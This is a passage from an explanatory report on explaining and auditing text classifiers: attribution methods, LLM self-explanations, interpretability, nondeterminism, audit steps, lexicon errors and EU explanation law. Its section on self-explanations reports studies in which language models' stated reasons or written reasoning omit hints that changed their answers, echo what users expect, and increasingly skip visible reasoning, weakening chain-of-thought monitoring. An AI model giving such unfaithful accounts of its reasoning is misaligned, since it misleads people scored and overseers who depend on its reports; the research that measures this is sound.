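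Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the trouble goes deeper than badly chosen settings. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that when inputs do not interact each gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Suppose that a user wants to know from an input's share whether the score would rise or fall if that input increased slightly. For a reasonably flexible class of models, any rule the user applies to the shares must satisfy

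specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity and sensitivity are the rule's worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model the user wants to tell apart. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both and reaches the same limit. The proof uses two models that behave in opposite ways near the text but give the input the same share, because they differ further away.

Trained networks might not share the problems of these constructed models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some on tables of data and on images. They found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at this kind of question. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on some tables but not on images. They did not test text. Their proof also requires inputs that can take more than a few values, which is true of the numbers inside a BERT model but not of a word that is either present or absent. The theorem is therefore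 a reason for caution about SHAP on whole words, but it does not prove that SHAP fails there. A positive share can still mislead, as the "good" in "not good" shows.

Some inputs carry nearly the same information, such as two words that usually occur together, and two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and complete, meaning that it ranks them all. An organisation that retrains its classifier every year could therefore give different main reasons in different years for the same score on the same message, and each reason might be faithful to that year's model. The overlapping lexicon categories in the previous section cause a similar problem, but an auditor can see that overlap in the word lists.

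### Asking the model for its reasons

An LLM can also generate its own explanation. This takes a few more tokens, needs no special access and produces a paragraph that anyone can read. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful. They argue that an LLM generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. And because LLMs tend to agree with their users, the reasons may be the ones the user expected.

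Early tests planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right answer was always "A". In another, they suggested an answer in the prompt. The cues cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

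Written reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones are swayed by hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to test.

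An explanation can be unfaithful because it omits a cue that affected the decision or because it cites one that made no difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that counts both errors. Researchers insert a change into each text and record whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. The score is the correlation between these two records across the dataset. If 20 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the explanations mention 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.58. The paper also uses the two records as a training reward, so that a model learns to mention an insertion only when it changed the decision.

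The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, drawn from real datasets, and asked for a yes-or-no classification with an explanation, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other LLMs then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

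gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% correct to 86%, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. Depending on the model family, they raised the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. This small difference suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have guessed from its answers.

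Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

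These failures matter more than the average gain to someone who has to defend individual scores. At the commercial models' failure rates, an organisation that issued 1,000 explanations could expect 60 to 90 of them to mislead a reader about a similar case, and it would not know which ones. The datasets were also tidy lists of facts about a person. Free text contains many more details that could affect a model's output, so its classifications may be harder to explain.

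*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports a less favourable result on another yes-or-no task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The self-explanations were fluent and took little computing to produce, but they were only weakly faithful, and changing the prompt did not fully solve the problem. Post hoc methods were substantially more reliable but needed much more computing. The paper's own tool, Ellmer, uses the self-explanation as a first guess about what mattered, to guide the post hoc method's search. This seems sensible, since a wrong guess then wastes time instead of ending up in a letter to the person scored.

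Written reasoning may also become a less complete record of how models reach their answers as they improve. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so it is likely to grow. Classifying a short message is rarely hard, and current models can usually do it without writing any reasoning, so any reasoning they do write may have had little effect on the label.

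### Looking at features inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a layer's numbers to detect a property of the text, such as whether it contains a negation. A successful probe shows that the layer contains this information, but not that the model used it for the score.

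A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For a single classification, they might find that a feature for complaints about service was active on the word "waited". They can then switch this feature off, run the model again and see how much the score changes. This is better evidence than a probe provides because it tests whether the feature affected the result.

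The list of active features looks a little like a lexicon's list of matched categories, but the feature names are people's guesses about what thousands of numbers have in common, and the rewritten numbers never match the originals exactly. More elaborate methods trace how features in one layer activate features in the next. Anthropic researchers wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their version gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is useful for research, but an organisation relying on such methods could hardly promise an explanation to everyone it scores.

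These methods need the model's learned numbers and the values it computes for each text. An organisation has access to these if it runs its own BERT-type model or uses an open-weight LLM. With a hosted model, normally only the provider has them. The organisation also needs a sparse autoencoder for the exact model it uses. Researchers have published some for popular open-weight models, but fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers, so a published autoencoder may fit a fine-tuned classifier less well. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that only people with advanced expertise can use the results.

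Applying an attribution method layer by layer is easier, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) calculated SHAP values at two stages of a BERT sentiment model. In one film review, which said that the actors bring "a fresh, quirky charm to the formula", these words had a negative value at the embedding layer, where the program looks up each token's numbers, and a strongly positive one at the encoder, where attention combines them. Thogesan and colleagues suggest that the embedding layer associates such words with criticism in context, which is doubtful because the tokens have not yet influenced each other at this stage. Researchers can easily think of an explanation for almost any pattern of attributions, but only a further test can show whether it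 is true.

### When an approximate explanation may be enough

Supporters of these methods point out that most people who ask about a score want to know whether a particular phrase made the difference, not how 85 million numbers produced it. Anyone who can rerun the model can test this by changing the phrase. Suppose that a classifier rates a customer's letter 0.81 for hostility, with a threshold of 0.5, and the explanation attributes the score to the words "you people". A reviewer replaces them with "your staff" and the score falls to 0.34. The phrase made the difference in this letter, at least compared with that replacement. The test works the same way whether the explanation came from SHAP, the LLM itself or a colleague's guess.

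Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once a user has defined the question precisely, running the model many times on altered inputs can beat elaborate attribution methods. Mayne and colleagues defend self-explanations on similar grounds, having found them imperfect but useful for predicting behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating an LLM's reasons as arguments for a person to assess, and using them to put a technical explanation into plain language. However, they do not accept usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness, and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

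Changing the text can also mislead the reviewer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an LLM's output, and that an LLM may still predict a sentiment when no words expressing one remain. An LLM may also give the original letter a different score on a second run. The reviewer should therefore score the unchanged letter several times to measure this variation, then try several natural replacements for the phrase instead of leaving a gap. If the unchanged letter scores between 0.76 and 0.84 and five different replacements all score below 0.4, that is convincing evidence that the phrase raised the score. If the replacements range from 0.3 to 0.8, the score depends too much on the replacement's wording for the reviewer to attribute the original result to the phrase.

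The test also covers only the changes someone thought to make. The phrase "you people" may have pushed the score over the threshold only because the letter also contained spelling mistakes typical of a second-language writer, and a reviewer who never corrected the spelling would not find out. A lexicon's trace lists everything that counted, so the reviewer can rule out spelling by checking that no entry or rule responds to it, whereas with a neural model the reviewer has to suspect the spelling first and then test it. Whether a tested but incomplete explanation is acceptable depends on the stakes for the person scored and the applicable legal standard.

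## Auditing a disputed score and finding hidden errors

Suppose a company uses a lexicon to score staff messages for anger, and the program flags an engineer for writing "Critical fault on the mail server. Please reboot before the critical update tonight." If the engineer objects, an auditor with the right records can settle the dispute in a few minutes, and could usually make some progress even if the classifier were a neural network. It is much harder to discover that the same program has wrongly flagged dozens of other engineers or missed hundreds of angry messages, because people don't dispute scores they don't know about.

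### Checking one disputed score

For the engineer's message, the audit would go like this:

1. Recover the text and the version. The auditor needs the text exactly as the program received it, which may include a signature or a quoted reply that the engineer did not write. The auditor also needs the word list, code and threshold that were in use that day.
2. Rerun the program. Two of the 13 words are on the anger list, so the score is 15.4%, the same as in the log and well over the company's threshold of 5%.
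3. Trace the score. Both matches are the word "critical".
4. Change the suspect words. With "urgent" in place of "critical", the score is 0.
5. Decide. The program followed its rules, but a person who knows the work can see that "critical" meant "urgent" here. The arithmetic was right and the flag was wrong.
6. Record the text, the version, the results and the reason for the decision.

If the rerun's score differs from the logged one, the auditor must first find out why, because a trace of the new score would not explain the old one. Someone may have edited the list. Logging a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, makes such edits detectable, because any edit changes the code.

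With a lexicon, the auditor can also search the logs for every message in which "critical" was the only word that matched, to find other people whom the company flagged through the same mistake.

A BERT-type model on the company's own machines allows most of the same steps. The company has to keep the model's learned weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the threshold and the versions of the software libraries. The auditor should also check the length of the text, because a standard BERT model takes at most 512 tokens and programs often cut off the rest, so the disputed passage may never have reached the model. A rerun on the same setup should match the log, but a different graphics card or library version may change the last few digits of the score. This can reverse the label only when the score is very close to the threshold, for example if 0.50003 becomes 0.49998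 and the threshold is 0.5, so the log should contain the unrounded score.

In place of a trace, the auditor has an attribution method's list of suspect words, which step 4 then has to test.

With a hosted LLM, the log must include the full prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the complete response. One rerun proves little because the answer may vary. Even if 50 reruns all give the label "angry", each run could still have a 6% chance of giving another label. A model with that chance would give "angry" every time in about one in 22 sets of 50 reruns.

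| Step | Lexicon | Stored BERT-type model | Hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Identical score | Same score on the same setup | Many runs needed, if the model still exists |
| Trace | Complete | Attribution, which is approximate | Self-explanation, which may be unfaithful |
| Change words | One run per change | One run per change | Many runs per change |

### Why identical runs can differ

Hosted LLMs often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A computer that kept three significant digits would add 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right and get 1,230, because rounding removes each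 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,240.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. A server groups requests into batches, and its software divides up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics chip has many cores, which finish their work at unpredictable times. But when Thinking Machines had a chip multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results were identical. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. An auditor should therefore spread the reruns over different times of day.

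The differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. But once the model picks a different token, everything after it can change. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight LLM, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

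A classifier that outputs a single word has only one chance to diverge between runs, so a clear-cut message will probably get the same label every time. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its label, so it has many more chances to diverge. Borderline messages are the most likely to change label, and people probably dispute them more often than clear-cut ones.

The company's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. An organisation that runs its own open-weight model can choose to accept the slowdown, but one that uses a hosted model needs the provider to apply the fix.

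### Silent updates and retired models

A provider can also change the model itself. Dima and colleagues note that a provider may, without telling its customers, switch to a newer version, for example, or to a model of a different size or one that stores its learned numbers less precisely. They cite a comparison of two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a few months apart, which found that the models had improved at some tasks and become worse at others. Four of the OpenAI models in their own study had been retired by January 2024, so an outside auditor could not rerun a score from any of them.

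Dima and colleagues developed a way to detect such changes from a model's writing. They have the model write many texts from fixed prompts, such as product reviews, and score each text on features that include LIWC categories and VADER sentiment. Later they repeat the exercise and compare the two sets of scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

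D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) is the share of the earlier texts that score x or less, and F₂(x) is the share of the later texts that do. If 60% of the earlier texts and 45% of the later ones score 0.3 or less, D is at least 0.15. With 500 texts in each set, D would exceed about 0.086 by chance only 5% of the time. Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm, so the 5% threshold is divided by the number of tests. With 20 features, the threshold for each is 0.25%.

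A simpler check for an organisation that only needs labels is to keep a few hundred texts with their original labels and have the model label them again every month. If three or four labels usually change but 35 change one month, the provider has probably changed the model.

Repeated runs and word changes can test a disputed score only while the model that produced it is still available. When a decision could seriously harm someone, the organisation should therefore do both checks at the time and keep the results. Running the text through the model's successor gives a second opinion from a different classifier, which may be useful but does not explain the original score. An organisation can avoid losing access to the original classifier by using a lexicon or a stored model, as long as it also keeps software that can run the old files.

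### Automatic messages that looked like anger

The word "critical" caused the same mistake on a much larger scale in a study of September 11, 2001. Three German psychologists, Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, used LIWC to count the words for sadness, anxiety and anger in pager messages from that day, which WikiLeaks had published. According to the University of Mainz's *Sadness, fear, anger*, the data contained 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers. The team reported in 2010 that anger had risen continuously throughout the day.

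Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched a set of pager messages for each of LIWC's anger words and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 (36%) came from nearly identical messages that a computer sent to a single pager, asking someone to reboot a machine. Each contained "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as an anger word. These messages began at 11:42 a.m. and reached a steady rate of about 552 an hour by 3:30 p.m. People were sending fewer messages by then, so the automatic ones made up a growing share of the total, which looked like growing anger.

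Without that pager's messages, the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Messages still contained about twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it (0.039 per message against 0.019), but Pury found no clear further rise during the day. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reported that the original team accepted within days that the automatic messages had distorted its results for anger. The team said its results for sadness and anxiety were unaffected.

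A trace of any one of these messages would have exposed the mistake, but nobody had a reason to ask for one. A computer had sent the messages, so no sender would dispute a score, and the researchers were analysing averages over half-hour periods. Because the data was full of technical codes, they counted only words that LIWC recognised, but this did not prevent the mistake because "critical" was one of those words.

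Pury, who studies courage, found the problem by accident. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she had opened the messages in Excel to look for signs of bravery, and the program showed them line by line. She advises other researchers to read samples of each keyword in context and look for repeated false matches. Anyone who uses a lexicon can do this quickly by listing the words that produce the most matches in each category, and then the most frequent messages. "Critical" produced more than a third of the anger matches, so it would have stood out. A BERT-type model has no matches to list, but the user can still look for duplicates among the highest-scoring texts.

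### Common words that mislead

A few words account for a large share of the matches in any large collection of text, so one badly chosen common word can cause more errors than hundreds of rare ones. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, measured this in 50,115 annual reports from American companies. They used the Harvard list of negative words from the General Inquirer, developed by psychologists and sociologists, and found that 73.8% of the matches were words that are not usually negative in business. "Tax" and "costs" each accounted for nearly 5% of all matches. The list also included "vice", which in company reports usually appears as part of the title "vice-president".

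Nearly every company mentions tax, so counting that word as negative mostly adds noise, which makes real relationships harder to detect. Counting "mine" and "cancer" is worse because those words identify mining and pharmaceutical companies, which can create false relationships. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" supplied over a quarter of the negative matches. If mining shares fell that year for some other reason, a researcher might conclude that the companies' gloomy language had predicted the fall.

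Loughran and McDonald then made their own list of 2,337 negative words by examining how companies use them. When they sorted companies into five groups by their share of negative words, the Harvard list showed no pattern in how share prices moved after a report came out. Their own list showed a strong one, with lower returns for the companies that used more negative words. They also found that a different weighting could rescue much of the Harvard list. In simplified notation, it gives each word in a report the weight

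w = (1 + log tf) ÷ (1 + log a) × log(N ÷ df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the report, a is the average word count in that report, N is the number of reports and df is the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so the last factor cuts its weight by over 90%. With this weighting, the two lists generally produced similar results. The weighting also makes an audit harder, because a word's weight depends on the whole collection and changes whenever someone adds a report. To recompute an old score, the auditor needs the N and df from that time as well as the word list.

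Even a list made for the purpose needs checking. "Critical" is on the new list too, and it accounts for 1.6% of the negative matches in the section where managers discuss their results. Many of these probably come from the routine heading "critical accounting policies". A word's tone can also change over time. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the list's negative words had become less negative in annual reports. A list that is never updated would give the same report the same score every time, but its scores would gradually become a worse measure of tone.

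A list can also work differently for different groups of people. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared scores from over a billion tweets with surveys of how people in 1,208 American counties rated their lives. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive emotion words had lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). "Lol", "love" and "good" supplied about a quarter of the positive matches, and all three were more common in poorer and less happy counties. When the researchers removed these words, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13.

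That is still a weak correlation, and the researchers chose which words to remove after seeing the results, so the improvement might be smaller on new data. But it shows that three entries out of several hundred could reverse the direction of a finding. Some negative words failed in the opposite way. "Frustrating", "embarrassing" and "critical" were more common in happier counties, perhaps because older and better-educated people used them more.

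Models that learned their weights from data did better in this study. The best, which the team trained on the counties' own survey results, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Jaidka and colleagues note that such models treat words like "taxes" and "mortgages" as signs of well-being, because people in prosperous places use them more. This helps to estimate a county's average, but it would be troubling in a score for one person, who might get a higher well-being score simply for owning a house.

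### What a search rule misses

The errors so far came from words that matched when they shouldn't have, and those words appear in the trace. When an angry message contains no listed word, the trace contains nothing about it. Lawyers ran into this problem decades ago. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied a team defending a company in a large lawsuit, which had to search about 40,000 documents. The team used IBM's STAIRS program, which found documents containing chosen words or combinations of words. Anyone could read these search rules and see why a document had matched.

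Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results and asked for more searches until they confirmed in writing that they were satisfied they had reached that level. Blair and Maron then measured the results for 40 requests. On average, 79% of the documents found were relevant, but the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents.

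To estimate the second figure, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. They gave these to the lawyers without telling them that they weren't ordinary search results. Since Blair and Maron didn't sample the rest of the collection, the 20% recall figure is a maximum.

The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because they saw only the documents that the program had found, and most of those were useful. Blair and Maron blame the assumption that people can foresee the exact words a useful document will contain. Someone who searches for "accident" will not find a memo about "the unfortunate incident", and may not think of that phrase until they have read the memo. More skilled searching might not have helped much. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with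 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 20% comes from one lawsuit, in which people wrote the searches as they went along, so it is weak evidence about a carefully built lexicon. An LLM might well recognise "the unfortunate incident", but its users would have the same blind spot because they also see only what it flags, and they could become just as overconfident.

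### Whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes

Supporters of lexicons may reply that people who can see how a score was calculated will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

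People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its price estimates, but they did not use the model any better. On ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other people followed a black box with eight features, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's estimate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third, everyone estimated the price before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers had distracted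 people from the apartment.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models that experts usually consider easy to interpret. The more calculations a model needed, the less accurately people could work out its output or predict how a change in the input would alter it. A long VADER trace may therefore be less useful to a reviewer than a short one, even though both are complete.

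These participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks, and an auditor with one disputed message and plenty of time may do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that transparency also helped them design an apartment the model would get wrong, because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. So a visible word list is probably more useful to someone looking for its faults than to a manager who glances at its scores all day.

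They recommend that people make their own judgement before seeing the model's, though they had not tested this advice directly. A company could have reviewers read each message and write down whether it sounds angry before they open the trace. The program could also give warnings like the one in the fourth experiment, for example when a message is very short or when one word supplies every match, both of which are true of the engineer's message.

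### Checks that work on any classifier

Reviewers can estimate how much a classifier misses by labelling a random sample of the texts it did not flag. Suppose that the company's program flagged 200 of 10,000 messages, and that 150 of those really were angry. Reviewers read 500 of the other 9,800 and find five angry ones, or 1%. This suggests that the program missed about 98 angry messages in total:

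recall = 150 ÷ (150 + 98) = 60%

This estimate is rough because the reviewers found only five angry messages. The 95% confidence interval for the share of angry messages runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so recall could be between 40% and 82%. Even if the reviewers had found none, recall could have been as low as about 72%.

Reading more messages narrows the range, but this is slow when true cases are rare. Blair and Maron had the same problem. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so they sampled from the more promising parts of the collection. The company could do the same with messages about refunds or missed deadlines. If it also takes a smaller sample from the remaining messages and scales up each sample's result separately, it gets an estimate for the whole collection instead of only a maximum. The reviewers should see flagged and unflagged messages mixed together,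 so they don't know which ones the program flagged.

To check for a particular fault, a tester can write pairs of sentences that differ in one respect and compare their scores. The score should change when "I am angry about the delay" becomes "I am not angry about the delay", but not when one person's name replaces another, or when "urgent" replaces "critical" in a message about a server. Suppose a tester swaps two names in 100 sentences, and the first name gets the higher score in 18, the second in four, and the rest are tied. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about four times in 1,000. The organisation can keep the sentences and rerun them whenever someone edits the lexicon or the provider changes the model.

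A tester has to suspect a fault before testing for it, and few people would have suspected "lol". A comparison by group can reveal problems that nobody predicted. The company should have reviewers label messages from each group, then compare the program's recall and false alarms between groups. Comparing average scores is not enough, because one group may really be angrier than another. At least some reviewers should know how the group normally writes. Otherwise, the reviewers may make the same mistake with "critical" as the program.

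Suppose reviewers find 300 calm messages from engineers and 300 from other staff, and the program has flagged 36 of the engineers' messages and six of the others. The false-alarm rate is 12% for engineers and 2% for other staff. If engineers write 5% of the company's calm messages, the overall rate is only 2.5%, and a manager who saw just that figure would have no reason to look further.

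## Legal duties to explain an automated decision

In the European Union, a person scored by a lexicon can have the same right to an explanation as a person scored by an LLM. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines profiling as "any form of automated processing" that uses personal data to evaluate someone. Counting angry words in an employee's messages fits that definition. Whether the employer must explain the score depends on how it used the score and how that affected the employee. The EU's AI Act covers a classifier based partly on how it works, so some lexicons probably fall outside it.

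### When the GDPR requires an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text mentions recruitment without human involvement and automatic refusals of online credit applications. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

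Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone the right to ask an organisation whether it has taken such a decision about them, and to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information even if nobody asks.

In the example of the engineer whose message a lexicon flagged for the word "critical", the company has not taken an automated decision if a manager reads the message, sees that it is harmless and drops the matter. It therefore owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The engineer could still ask for a copy of their personal data, which would normally include the score. If the program had cut the engineer's bonus automatically, the company would have to explain how. A crisis line's queue is a harder case. Moving someone up does them no harm, but a person who waited an hour because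 the program missed their message could argue that this affected them significantly.

In many organisations a person formally takes the decision but nearly always follows the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case like this in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. SCHUFA did not itself grant or refuse credit, as the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* points out. The court ruled that calculating the score was still an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which had not calculated it, rather than on the agency, which understood it.

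A vendor that scores job applicants for employers may therefore owe those applicants an explanation, even if it markets the score as advice. The same reasoning probably applies within one organisation. If a company's reviewers reversed only three of the 1,000 automatic rejections they looked at, the company would struggle to show that people were making the decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. The European Parliament and Council's separate *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act but did not change the GDPR's explanation rights.

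### What the explanation must contain

The main ruling on this question is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, and a second court then had to work out what the company should have told her.

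The second court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the data the company had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the company had really used that formula. An auditor would want much the same information.

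The CJEU set a different standard, ruling that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

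The court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining a calculation.

A lexicon's trace could therefore fail the legal test even though it is complete. VADER's log entry for "not very good" records every step of the calculation, but few complainants would understand "× −0.74". The organisation would have to rewrite the entry in ordinary sentences, which is easy because it already knows exactly how the score was calculated. An organisation using a neural network can easily produce readable sentences, particularly if an LLM writes them, but it may not know whether they describe what the model "actually applied".

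Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that an organisation that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A vendor may therefore keep its word list from a complainant in some cases, but it cannot decide this alone. Its customers should check that their contracts allow them to give the list to an authority.

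### Two replies to a rejected applicant

Suppose that an employer asks job applicants to describe a disagreement at work, and automatically rejects anyone whose answer scores too low for teamwork. A rejected applicant asks for an explanation. If the employer used a lexicon, it could reply:

> A computer program rejected your application, and nobody read it first. The program looked only at your answer to question 3 and calculated what share of its words were on our list of teamwork words. Two of your 180 words, "team" and "helped", were on the list, so you scored 1.1%. We rejected everyone below 2%. If you had replaced two of your other words with listed ones, such as "together" and "shared", you would have reached the interview stage. The score affects only this application. We enclose the answer we scored. You can tell us why you disagree and ask a member of staff to reconsider the decision.

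This letter probably meets the CJEU's standard. It identifies the data, describes the procedure in plain language and shows what would have changed the result. The employer could improve it by adding a sentence on who chose the words and why the threshold is 2%, since the court asked for principles as well as procedure.

The letter also shows a weakness in the employer's method. If the applicant wrote "we sorted it out between us", they described teamwork without using any listed word, and they can now point this out to the person who reviews the decision. The CJEU said the main purpose of the right to information is to let people contest a decision effectively, which they cannot do without knowing the reasons for it.

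If the employer used an LLM, it might write:

> A language model rated your answer 0.42 for teamwork, and we rejected everyone below 0.50. You solved the problem alone and gave your colleagues little credit.

Many applicants would find this more satisfying than a word count, but it probably fails. If the second sentence came from the LLM, it is a self-explanation, and the employer has no evidence that it is faithful. The letter also leaves out what the employer asked the model to do and whether the model saw the rest of the application. A better version would be:

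> We sent your answer to question 3, without your name or the rest of your application, to a language model, a type of AI program. We asked it to rate from 0 to 1 how well the answer showed that you work with other people. It rated yours 0.42, and we automatically rejected everyone below 0.50. We cannot trace how the model arrived at this number, so we tested the model. We ran your original answer 20 times and got ratings from 0.40 to 0.45. When we changed "I fixed it myself" to "we fixed it together", the ratings rose to between 0.57 and 0.63. Correcting your spelling made no difference. The score affects only this application. We enclose the answer we scored. You can tell us why you disagree and ask a member of staff to reconsider the decision.

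This letter has a reasonable chance of meeting the standard. Every statement in it describes something the employer did or measured, and it uses the kind of comparison the CJEU suggested. The weak point is the word "principles". The employer could argue that the principle it applied was its instruction to the model. The applicant could reply that the instruction shows only what the employer wanted, and that nobody knows how the model used it.

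The court's suggestion also fits CK's case better than this one. Her credit profile used items such as date of birth, address and sex, which Dun & Bradstreet could have varied one at a time. A 180-word answer can be changed in countless ways, and the employer tested two of them. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether two were enough.

The LLM letter also took 60 runs, compared with three for a stored BERT-type model. The employer could write the lexicon letter from its log alone.

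### Which classifiers count as AI under the AI Act

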